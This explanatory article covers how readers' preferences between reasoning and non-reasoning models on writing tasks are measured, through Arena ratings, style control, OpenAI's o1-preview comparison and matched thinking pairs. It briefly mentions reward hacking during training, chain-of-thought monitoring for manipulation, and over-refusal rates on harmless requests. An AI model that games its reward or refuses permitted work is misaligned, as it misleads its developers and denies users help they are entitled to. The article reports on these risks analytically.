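# Human preference evaluations of reasoning models on writing and personal tasks

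## Reasoning models and how preferences between answers are measured

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, the company's evaluators preferred it to the older GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. Unlike GPT-4o, o1-preview reasoned at length before answering. Most leading models now do the same, so it is useful to know whether reasoning itself makes a letter or a story better to read, or whether newer models write better for other reasons.

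Whether the best writing models are now reasoning models is a separate question from whether readers prefer those models because they reason. A reasoning model can rank first for stories even if its reasoning contributed nothing to that result. Much of the confusion on this subject comes from people treating evidence on one question as an answer to the other.

### What a reasoning model is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, in which it can try an approach, check it and drop it, while a non-reasoning model starts its answer immediately. According to OpenAI's developer documentation as of November 2026, the chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Companies call this stage "thinking". A thinking mode is a setting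 that turns it on, and reasoning effort is a setting for how much of it the model does. OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought, so a person comparing two answers normally judges only the finished text.

The habit comes from post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after its initial training on a large body of text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, credits large-scale reinforcement learning but gives no recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish one. For each question, as DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes it, the model writes sixteen attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against test cases, and gives a reward for a correct result. (A second reward goes to attempts that keep the working inside its designated markers.) The training algorithm then scores each attempt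 against its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the sixteen attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. This reward doesn't measure the length or quality of the working. The chains of thought still grew longer over training, with more checking and backtracking, presumably because such attempts reached the right answer more often.

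*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the usual name for this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verification function returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

No function can verify that a condolence letter is good. *StoryAlign* (2026), a paper on reward models for fiction, attributes the difficulty to the lack of standard solutions and the subjectivity of the judgement. A program can check some parts of a writing task, and the *Tulu 3* training set includes instructions with constraints that can be tested this way. A program can confirm that a cover letter has three paragraphs and avoids a given word, but not that an employer would want to read it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives. Human ratings are expensive, especially when people must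 supply them during training. Fixed datasets of past preferences have to be very large. The remaining option is a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would like. This approach is open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds features that raise the predicted score without improving the text.

DeepSeek-AI also says dependable reward models are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement-learning stage, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. These preferences came from another DeepSeek model, which picked the better of two answers, and not from people. The training that turns a chat model into a reasoning model therefore aims at correct answers, and any improvement in prose has to come as a side effect or from another stage. Reasoning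 might well help with planning a plot or keeping to an awkward brief, but the gains in mathematics may not carry over to writing.

### From votes to a preference rate

When a task has no right answer to check against, evaluators ask people which of two answers they prefer. On Arena, the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types any prompt, two anonymous models reply side by side, and the user votes before the site reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because a large crowd can't easily share one grading standard. They also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name.

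Evaluations differ in who writes the prompts and who judges the answers. OpenAI had its human trainers vote on anonymised answers to challenging, open-ended prompts. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes how the data company Scale AI interrupts people during their own conversations and invites them to compare the model they were using with another chosen at random. The difference matters a good deal for personal tasks, because someone who asks for help with a message to her brother can judge the answers by what she knows of him, which a hired judge can't do.

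Blinding hides the models' names but few other clues to their identity. A regular user may recognise a model by its headings and bullet points. When both answers appear as the models generate them, a long pause before one suggests that it comes from a reasoning model.

The result of such a test is a preference rate, the share of comparisons in which judges choose one model's answer over the other's, with 50% as parity. The rate depends on how the evaluator treats ties. Arena lets judges vote "tie" or "both are bad" as well as for either model. Scale AI offers "both good" and "both bad" and counts either as half a win for each side. If A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, B wins 30 and 30 are ties, A's rate is 55% with ties as half-wins, 57% with ties excluded, and 40% as a share of all votes, which looks like a loss even though A won more often than B. A published rate should therefore be accompanied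 by its tie rule. A forced choice, with no tie option, avoids the ambiguity and picks up faint preferences, but judges who see no difference then choose more or less at random, which pulls the rate towards 50%.

It also needs an interval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends the Wilson score interval, which is more reliable than the simplest textbook formula when a rate is close to 0 or 1. For an observed rate p from n comparisons, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

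(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If A wins 55 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 45% to 64%, so B may well be the better-liked model. If A wins 550 of 1,000, the interval runs from 52% to 58%. Both intervals assume independent votes. If 50 people all read the same six stories, their 300 votes aren't independent, and the formula will make the result look more precise than it is.

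### Bradley-Terry ratings

A leaderboard has to rank dozens of models, most of which have met one another rarely or never. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a strength s and supposes that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B), so that a model three times as strong as its opponent wins three votes in four. Leaderboards usually publish a rating R, where s = 10^(R/400). Putting that into the formula, with d for A's rating minus B's, gives

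P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. The ratings use the same scale as Elo ratings in chess, and many people still call them Elo scores, although Chiang and colleagues switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry because it gives better statistical estimates. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so adding 200 points to every model's rating changes no predictions.

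The gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are smaller in practice than they look. With a 10-point gap, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−10/400)), or 51.4%. The last column below shows roughly how many direct, independent votes are needed to distinguish each win rate from 50% at 95% confidence.

| Rating gap | Expected preference rate | Votes needed to clear 50% |
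| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 750 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

When two models have similar ratings, each rating point between them changes the win rate by about a seventh of a percentage point. A model with a 25-point lead may rank several places higher, but voters still choose the lower-ranked model 46 times in 100.

Leaderboards also publish intervals for ratings and can use them to rank models. In the scheme that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

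*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena, points out that the rating method assumes transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, the ratings imply that A beats C, even if voters have never compared the two directly. The rating model also makes a stronger assumption, that the odds multiply. If voters favour A over B by three to two, and B over C by three to two, it predicts that they will favour A over C by nine to four, or 69% of the time. Preferences between short stories may not follow either rule. Ratings also average over people. If half of all readers want spare prose and half want ornate prose, a model that writes spare prose and one that writes ornate prose will get equal ratings, even though every reader prefers one to the other.

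### Style control

Voters may favour long answers with plenty of headings and bold type whatever those answers contain. Arena's remedy dates from August 2024, about two weeks before o1-preview, when the site's founders published it as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The fuller text, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. In rating points it looks like this:

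P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + c·x)/400))

In this formula, x measures how far the two answers differ in some feature, and c is the number of points that feature is worth to voters. The software estimates c and the ratings together from the votes. For length, x is the difference in tokens divided by the sum, so a gap of 20 tokens matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The original version has one term each for length, headers, bold text and lists.

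The term removes the part of a model's lead that any answer of the same length and formatting would have gained. Suppose A always writes twice as much as B, so x is one third, and c for length is 120 (both figures are invented). Length then accounts for 40 points. A's raw lead of 50 points, a 57.1% preference rate, would fall to 10 points, or 51.4%.

Style control in this form adjusts for almost nothing that a literary reader would call style, such as rhythm, imagery, cliché and tone of voice. Arena later added a control for sentiment, but that is still far from prose style. The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality, since a longer story may be better because it has room for a second character. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. They give the example of a chain-of-thought explanation, which could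 make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

### Three contrasts

Studies that seem to compare models with and without reasoning often involve models that also differ in other ways, and how much they differ depends on the pair.

A vote between GPT-5 and GPT-4o compares two products released more than a year apart. Reasoning is one of many differences between them, which may also include the base model, the training data, the preference training and the default tone. Such a vote can show which product readers prefer, and enough of them can show whether the best-liked writing models are reasoning models, but they can't show why. If every strong model of a given year reasons, reasoning models will fill the top of a writing leaderboard even if reasoning doesn't improve their prose.

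DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a closer comparison. Both were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they have the same size and pretraining. R1 also reuses V3's supervised training examples for tasks that don't call for reasoning. But verifiable-reward training isn't the only difference in their post-training. R1 was also trained on thousands of new examples of conversational thinking and went through the late round of preference rewards, which DeepSeek added specifically to bring the model closer to what people like. If readers prefer R1's letters to V3's, the difference comes from post-training, but a vote between the finished models can't show whether it comes from the reasoning part.

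The tightest control compares one model with thinking switched on and off. Scale AI treats the two settings of Anthropic's Claude models this way, as a single language model using different amounts of computation when it answers. The weights are identical, so any reliable difference between the answers is an effect of thinking first. The comparison does not measure the effects of reasoning training, because both settings have been through it. If that training made the model's prose drier or sharper, it did so in both. A result of 50% would therefore mean only that thinking before answering made no difference to readers.

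If thinking leads a model to write longer answers, style control removes any gain in preference that came from the added length. Scale AI also controls for loading time, but a model that thinks first is nearly always the slower one, so it is hard to separate raters' reactions to the wait, favorable or unfavorable, from their judgments of the text. The raw rate includes the effects of length and waiting, while the adjusted rate tries to remove them, so both are useful.

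Evaluators are also losing the option to compare flagship models with thinking on and off. OpenAI's documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept "none". According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 return an error when a developer tries to disable thinking, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 allows it at high effort or below. Evaluators can still test more thinking against less by comparing high effort with low on the flagship models, but this is a less clear test because these models adapt how much they think. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to think. On a request for a birthday message, the two settings may therefore do nearly the same thing.

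## OpenAI's 2024 comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it published many results on mathematics, coding and science tests, and one paragraph on which answers people preferred. Its human trainers, people paid to write and rate answers, voted between responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written each. OpenAI says the challenging, open-ended prompts covered "a broad spectrum of domains".

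The vote compared two released products that may have differed in more than reasoning. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the size, architecture or training of the o1 models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far o1-preview and GPT-4o differed apart from the reasoning. OpenAI also called o1-preview an early version and said it was still working to make the new model as easy to use as its current ones. If trainers found o1-preview's letters flat, the cause may have been the long reasoning or the unfinished state of the chat model.

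### Results by category

OpenAI says that trainers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o "by a large margin" in data analysis, coding and mathematics. They did not prefer it on some language tasks, which OpenAI doesn't name in its text. OpenAI concludes from these results only that o1-preview does not suit every use.

OpenAI published the results as a chart, without giving percentages in the text. According to the image description in *Imparare a ragionare con gli LLM* (2024), the Italian version of OpenAI's announcement, the chart has five horizontal bars with confidence intervals, an axis from 0 to 100 and a dashed reference line, presumably at 50%. The description calls the bars five models, but the test compared only two, so the bars must represent the five task categories.

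| Category | OpenAI's wording | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Preferred by a large margin | Trainers preferred o1-preview |
| Programming | Preferred by a large margin | Trainers preferred o1-preview |
| Data analysis | Preferred by a large margin | Trainers preferred o1-preview |
| Personal writing | Not named; one of the language tasks | Parity, or GPT-4o preferred |
| Text editing | Not named; probably one of the language tasks | Probably parity, or GPT-4o preferred |

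The entry for text editing is inferred from OpenAI's use of the plural "tasks", since personal writing and text editing are the only two language categories in the chart.

OpenAI's phrase "not preferred" can describe quite different results. Suppose o1-preview's preference rate for personal writing was 47% (an invented figure). With 400 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval would run from 42% to 52%, so the trainers might have had no real preference. With 2,000 votes, it would run from 45% to 49%, and it would be fair to say they slightly preferred GPT-4o.

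DeepLearning.AI reported that evaluators preferred GPT-4o's responses to prompts for "personal writing", a stronger claim than OpenAI made. This describes the chart fairly if the whole interval for personal writing lies below the dashed line, but overstates the result if the interval crosses it. The Decoder, in an article on o1-preview's early lead on Arena, which was based on just under 3,000 votes, reported only that the o1 models don't outperform GPT-4o in every area and added that many tasks don't need complex logical reasoning. The safe conclusion is that OpenAI's trainers did not prefer o1-preview for personal writing. OpenAI never claimed that GPT-4o writes better.

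On the same day, OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. OpenAI (2024) compared it with GPT-4o using the same method, and raters again preferred the reasoning model in reasoning-heavy domains but not in language-focused ones. However, o1-mini also had weaker general knowledge. OpenAI had optimised it for science and mathematics during pretraining, and said its knowledge of dates, biographies and trivia was about as good as that of the small GPT-4o mini. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, o1-mini scored 85.2% and GPT-4o 88.7%. Weaker general knowledge may well make a model write a duller speech, whether or not it reasons. The o1-preview result is more interesting because that model scored 90.8%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it.

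### How correct answers win votes

Much of o1-preview's lead in mathematics may have had little to do with how its answers read. Let a be the share of problems that o1-preview gets right and b the share that GPT-4o gets right. Suppose that trainers always choose the correct answer when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise split evenly. Then o1-preview wins every problem that it alone solves, plus half of those that both models solve or both fail. Problems that both solve count towards a and b alike and cancel out, which leaves

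preference rate for o1-preview = 50% + (a − b)/2

OpenAI reported that o1-preview got 85.5% right on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPT-4o 60.3%. If trainers always preferred a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise split evenly, they would prefer o1-preview about 63% of the time. On the 2024 AIME, a harder school competition, the models scored 44.6% and 9.3% on a single attempt, which gives 68%. Correctness alone can therefore produce a large margin, but these figures don't estimate the preference rates in OpenAI's chart, because the trainers saw other prompts and may not always have spotted the right answer.

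The choice of prompts also matters a lot. If both models can solve a problem, or neither can, a − b is zero and the formula gives 50%. By asking for challenging prompts, OpenAI probably got more problems of intermediate difficulty, where o1-preview was ahead. A sample of ordinary requests for help with percentages would probably have given a result closer to 50%.

Personal writing, such as a birthday letter, has no correct answer, so o1-preview had hardly any of this advantage there. It had a little more in text editing, where a model can miss or introduce grammatical errors, but GPT-4o presumably made few of them. The trainers' votes on language tasks therefore depended much more on taste.

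OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor o1-preview's chain of thought for signs of manipulation, for example, and said it therefore could not train the chain of thought on user preferences. Preference training could still shape the final text of a letter, but the model planned that letter in reasoning that OpenAI had deliberately not trained to match what users like.

### What OpenAI did not publish

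OpenAI did not say how many prompts it used, how many trainers voted, or how many votes each prompt received. It did not publish the trainers' instructions, the lengths of the answers, or how it treated ties. It also did not release the prompts and answers, so nobody else can repeat the vote with different judges.

The missing trainer instructions matter most for writing. A trainer told to pick the more helpful response may favor a letter that comes with tips for adapting it, while one told to pick the better letter may find the tips annoying. Without the response lengths, readers also can't apply style control to check whether trainers simply preferred the longer answer.

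Ties are a particular problem in editing, because two competent edits of the same paragraph can be nearly identical. If trainers compared 100 pairs of edits, they might see no difference in 60, prefer GPT-4o's in 24 and prefer o1-preview's in 16. o1-preview's win rate would be 46%, which looks close to parity, if the trainers had to choose and split the 60 evenly, but 40% if OpenAI dropped the ties.

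It is also unclear which version of GPT-4o the trainers saw. The heading of the o1-mini chart lists the other model as "chatgpt-4o-latest", OpenAI's API name for the version then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it used the same method for both comparisons, so o1-preview may have been compared with this version too. If so, a narrow loss on personal messages would be unsurprising, because OpenAI had tuned that version for conversation. It is also uncertain how much thinking o1-preview did. OpenAI says it evaluated o1 at the maximum thinking setting unless it specified otherwise, and it specified no setting for the preference vote on o1-preview.

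Refusals of harmless requests seem unlikely to explain the writing result. A model that declines such a request will usually lose the vote, but o1-preview complied with 93% of the harmless borderline requests in OpenAI's internal test, against 91% for GPT-4o. It also scored 97.6% on XSTest, a public set of such requests, against 92.4% for GPT-4o. These requests were not writing tasks, so the evidence is indirect.

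### Challenging prompts and other people's drafts

OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a writing prompt challenging. Such prompts may have many requirements, like a request for a wedding toast of under 200 words that mentions both grandmothers and avoids the groom's first marriage. If so, a model that can plan and check its work should do well on them, so the choice of prompts would have helped o1-preview and made its failure to win more telling.

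In its first impressions of o1, Scale AI reported that o1-preview led its leaderboard for precise instruction following with a score of 87.27, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The 1,054 prompts included text generation and brainstorming. Even so, OpenAI's trainers did not prefer o1-preview on language tasks, which suggests that they were judging something other than whether the model had followed instructions. This is only weak evidence, because the two tests used different prompts and different judges.

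A prompt can also be challenging because the situation is delicate, as with an apology to an estranged sister. Success then depends mainly on tone, which may not benefit from the kind of checking that helps a model meet a word limit. A sample full of such prompts could have lowered o1-preview's win rate. Either way, the result is weak evidence about the short, routine messages that people also ask chatbots to write.

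A more serious weakness is that the trainers don't know the user's situation. For example, a tenant might ask a model to tighten an email to her landlord. One edit keeps her blunt opening, and the other replaces it with a courteous one. A trainer may well vote for the courteous version, but the tenant wants the blunt one because she has already sent three polite emails without getting a reply. The trainer also can't tell whether an edit has added something false, such as a promise to pay by Friday, unless it contradicts the draft.

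Judges in this position can assess fluency, grammar and whether an edit followed the instructions, but they are much less able to judge whether the text still sounds like its author or whether its author would send it. Their votes probably favour visible polish, which would have helped whichever model rewrote more heavily. OpenAI published nothing that shows which one did. The trainers' votes are better evidence of how strangers react to the two models' writing than of which model is more useful to the person asking.

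### Later claims by developers

OpenAI's later tests didn't settle the matter. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), released with the full o1 model that December, includes another human comparison of o1 models with GPT-4o, on short political messages. The comparison measured persuasiveness, and people can find a message persuasive without thinking it well written. Persuading strangers also has little in common with writing a note to a friend.

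OpenAI again published preference rates by category in February 2025, when it launched GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model. Its testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on everyday, professional and creative queries. These categories are broader than those of 2024, and there are no separate figures for personal writing and editing. Neither model reasons before answering, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that OpenAI could make people prefer its models' creative work without adding reasoning.

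DeepSeek claimed that R1 was strong at creative writing and editing, and cited its win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard as support. Both are general benchmarks in which another language model picks the better answer across a mixture of tasks, so the win rates can't replace readers' votes on stories or letters.

The trainers in OpenAI's 2024 comparison voted without knowing which model had written each answer, unlike the users who objected when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. That backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT against its legacy model with 9 prompts*. Outsiders can no longer generate new answers for a similar blind test through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI has retired o1-preview and o1-mini from it.

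## Creative-writing votes on the Arena leaderboard

Arena still publishes creative-writing ratings for o1-preview and two 2024 versions of GPT-4o. o1-preview has the highest rating of the three, which is unexpected given the trainers' votes. Arena also lists about twenty models both with and without thinking, so its votes help show whether readers prefer writing produced with thinking.

### How a vote gets into the category

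Arena's users write their own prompts, and a language model labels which ones are creative writing. The category clearly includes a request for a sonnet but probably not one for an email to a landlord, so it covers only part of what people mean by help with writing.

The labels are fairly accurate when judged against those of larger models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes how the site compared candidate labellers with four larger models, treating a prompt as creative writing if at least two of the four did. The better candidate, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 85.6%, so about one in eight of the prompts it labelled creative didn't belong, and it missed about one in seven of those that did. Its accuracy was 97.0%, but a labeller that always answered "no" would have been right 89% of the time, because the three figures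 imply that only about 11% of the test prompts were creative writing. The mistakes probably blur the ratings without favouring any model, although a mislabelled logic puzzle written as a story would help a reasoning model.

Arena (2025) reported that creative writing's share of prompts had fallen over time, while the shares of hard prompts and coding had grown. If this means the site's users have become more technical, the people voting on creative writing have changed too.

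Arena then discards some votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It limits the number of votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of the total. This may matter more for creative writing than for coding, since people trying out a chatbot tend to ask for the same jokes and haikus. Arena also drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4% of votes), and since September 2025 it has dropped votes from users whose choices look arbitrary.

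In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start partway through a conversation. It turns 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two random models, and uses only the votes that pick a winner. The prompts in these battles are longer and harder, with more coding and instruction following. Arena found that the votes are biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies. It corrects for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model, much as style control does for length. In the table of 3 March, Arena (2026) counted 778,043 creative-writing votes. By 22 November, Arena (2026) counted 1,508,322, and the new battles presumably account for part of the rise.

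Arena gives less weight to battles that appear often, so that the most heavily sampled models don't dominate the ratings. Style control seems to be the default. When Arena switched its search leaderboard to ratings without style control in August 2025, it presented this as an exception, because style affected those votes differently.

In the March table, a model with 620 votes had a rating interval of ±24 points, one with about 1,100 votes had ±18, one with about 5,000 had ±9, and one with about 13,000 had ±6. Arena also gave a range of plausible ranks for each model. For the model in 100th place, which had 1,352 votes, the range was 72nd to 129th. For the model in 98th place, which had 6,546 votes, it was still 78th to 117th.

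Differences in rank in the middle of the leaderboard reflect very small differences in preference. In March, between about 60th and 200th place, models 20 places apart differed by 14 to 22 rating points, which corresponds to voters preferring the higher-ranked model 52% or 53% of the time. The leaderboard has since grown from 318 models to 425, so the same difference in rank probably reflects a slightly smaller difference in rating now.

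### The leaders in November 2026

Reasoning models rank highest in the table below. The last column shows how often voters would prefer the leader to each of the other models, as predicted by the rating formula.

| Rank | Model and effort setting | Rating | Leader's expected preference rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,525 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,521 | 50.6% |
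| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,518 | 51.0% |
| 4 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,518 | 51.0% |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,504 | 53.0% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,498 | 53.9% |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,489 | 55.2% |
| 15 | Claude Opus 4.7, without thinking | 1,482 | 56.2% |

The top 14 entries are all reasoning models. The first thirteen carry a label for reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Pro is 14th. The highest entry without thinking, Claude Opus 4.7, is 15th, but the gap is small, since the formula gives it a 44% chance of being preferred to the leader. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have no setting without thinking, so it is unknown how voters would rate them that way.

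Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee a high rank. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen, although Arena added GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort to its text leaderboard on 11 September, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two weeks later. A company's newer models don't always rank above its older ones. Claude Opus 4.6, added in February, is seventh, ahead of Opus 4.7. Neither Opus 4.8, added in June, nor Opus 5, added in July, is in the top fifteen.

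The order at the top may not last. On 20 November, Arena (2026) rated Fable 5.2 at 1,529, nine points ahead of Argon. Two days and about 6,000 votes later, the lead was four points. The effort labels also need some caution, because Arena listed Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen as "High" on 20 November and as "xHigh" on 22 November, with almost the same ratings. The change was presumably a label correction.

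### o1-preview and GPT-4o

Further down, the November table still has places for the models of 2024 and 2025. These are OpenAI's.

| OpenAI model | Reasoning model? | Creative-writing rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | Yes | 83 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March 2025 | No | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | Yes | 145 |
| o3 | Yes | 149 |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | 152 |
| GPT-5 (High) | Yes | 163 |
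| o1-preview | Yes | 169 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No | 203 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | No | 216 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 256 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 273 |

Arena's voters and OpenAI's raters roughly agree on o1-mini, which ranks below both GPT-4o versions and even below GPT-4o mini on Arena. The ranking of o1-preview is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's ratings, since it is 34 places above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 47 above the August version.

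The disagreement may be smaller than it appears from those numbers. At the March spacing, 34 places is about 30 points and 47 places is about 40, so Arena's voters would prefer o1-preview to the two GPT-4o versions roughly 54% and 56% of the time. OpenAI's wording would also fit a 49% preference for o1-preview, so the gap could be as small as five percentage points.

One plausible explanation is that raters in OpenAI's test judged personal writing, while Arena voters judged creative writing. A model that plans ahead might do well on a limerick with an awkward rhyme scheme and still write a stiff letter to a friend. Nobody can test this explanation without OpenAI's prompts.

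The version of GPT-4o probably matters more, because OpenAI may have compared o1-preview with the one in ChatGPT, which is neither of the 2024 entries in the table.​

The ChatGPT version was a strong chat model, tied for first place on hard prompts in LMSYS's August 2024 rankings even after style control. Versions of GPT-4o also differ widely in quality, or at least in popularity, since the ChatGPT version of March 2025 ranks 124 places above the August 2024 release. If the trainers saw a version from somewhere in that range, o1-preview could have lost to it on Arena as well.

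The voters differ too. Arena's users in late 2024 were probably curious about o1-preview and may have recognised it by its long pauses. If they expected it to be good, recognising it would have made them more likely to vote for it.

Style control could also account for some of the gap. When LMSYS introduced it, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. If the full-sized GPT-4o also won some of its votes through length and formatting, the adjustment would have lowered it relative to o1-preview. OpenAI did not mention making this adjustment in its comparison. Arena publishes its past leaderboards by date and category, with and without style control, so this can be checked. The autumn 2024 tables are also a better guide to o1-preview's initial performance than its rank two years later, which depends on every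 vote since.

The difference in versions looks like the most likely of these explanations, because changes to GPT-4o unrelated to reasoning moved it so far on the leaderboard.

 

DeepSeek's models fit the same pattern. R1 ranks 160th, 30 places above the original V3, which came from the same base model. But the March 2025 update to V3, also a non-reasoning model, ranks 135th, which is 55 places above the original V3 and slightly above the May 2025 update to R1, at 139th.

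### The same model with and without thinking

Matched pairs remove most of these complications. The November table has at least twenty of them.

| Model | Rank with thinking | Rank without | Places gained by thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 | 157 | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 120 | 141 | +21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74 | 95 | +21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57 | 63 | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 37 | −10 |
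| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 33 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 15 | +4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83 | 104 | +21 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 148 | 151 | +3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 113 | 140 | +27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 147 | 107 | −40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 134 | 102 | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 132 | 117 | −15 |
| Qwen3-235B, original | 222 | 168 | −54 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 166 | 154 | −12 |
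| Qwen3-Next-80B | 217 | 229 | +12 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 201 | 182 | −19 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 206 | 185 | −21 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 306 | 255 | −51 |

In two rows, the reasoning setting of one entry is a guess based on Arena's labels. Arena lists "GPT-5.1 (High)" and a plain "GPT-5.1", which presumably ran with little or no reasoning. It also lists "Qwen3-235B (Non-Thinking)" and a plain entry that presumably used reasoning.

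The thinking version ranks higher in ten pairs and lower in ten. The typical gap is about 20 places, which corresponds to a preference rate of 52% to 53% for the higher-ranked version if scores are spaced as they were in March. Many of the individual gaps could be noise. Every pair was in the same order on 20 November, but this adds little evidence because the two tables share more than 99% of their votes.

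The overall split is even, but the results differ by developer. The thinking version ranks higher in six of Anthropic's seven pairs, but in only four of the other developers' thirteen. It probably also ranks higher in an eighth Claude pair. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking scores 1,498, and the version without it is outside the top fifteen, so if Arena still lists that version, it trails by at least 16 points. The difference between developers may be because Anthropic trains its models to make better use of thinking when they write, or because other companies put more of their preference training into the mode that answers directly, but the votes can't establish which.

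Opus 4.7 is the only pair with both entries in the top fifteen, so it is the one to work through. The ratings are 1,489 with thinking and 1,482 without. A gap of 7 points gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) = 51.0%

If each rating has an interval of ±9, as was typical in March for a model with 5,000 votes, the interval for the gap is ±√(9² + 9²), or about ±13 points. The gap could then be anything from 6 points in favour of no thinking to 20 points in favour of thinking, which corresponds to a preference rate for thinking between 49% and 53%. Distinguishing a 51.0% preference from an even split would take about 9,400 direct votes between the two. Arena also lists the same median cost per task, $0.06, for both entries. If it measured the two separately, the High setting may not have added much thinking on a typical task, and comparing the pair would be a weak test of the effect of thinking.

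DeepSeek's results show how unstable these comparisons can be. The thinking version of V3.1 ranked 27 places above the non-thinking version, but with the V3.1-Terminus update, the thinking version ranked 40 places below. Arena added the Terminus pair a month after the V3.1 pair. A small change in post-training might have caused the reversal, but so might a shortage of votes. In March, two of DeepSeek's models had fewer than 460 votes each and intervals of ±27 points. If either was a Terminus entry, the 40-place gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

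Each Claude pair uses one set of weights, with thinking on or off. The research institute Ai2 trained its two Olmo 3.1 models separately, and Alibaba did the same with the Instruct and Thinking versions of its later Qwen3 models. Other training differences may therefore contribute to the gaps in these four pairs. The thinking model ranks higher in only one of them, Qwen3-Next. Other entries, such as GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5 (High), look like pairs but aren't. OpenAI trained the chat model separately, so thinking may not be why it ranks well ahead, at 138th compared with 163rd.

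If style control applies to these ratings, they also leave out any votes that thinking gained by making stories longer.

### Private testing and the Llama 4 case

The most detailed criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Its main complaint is that Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google.

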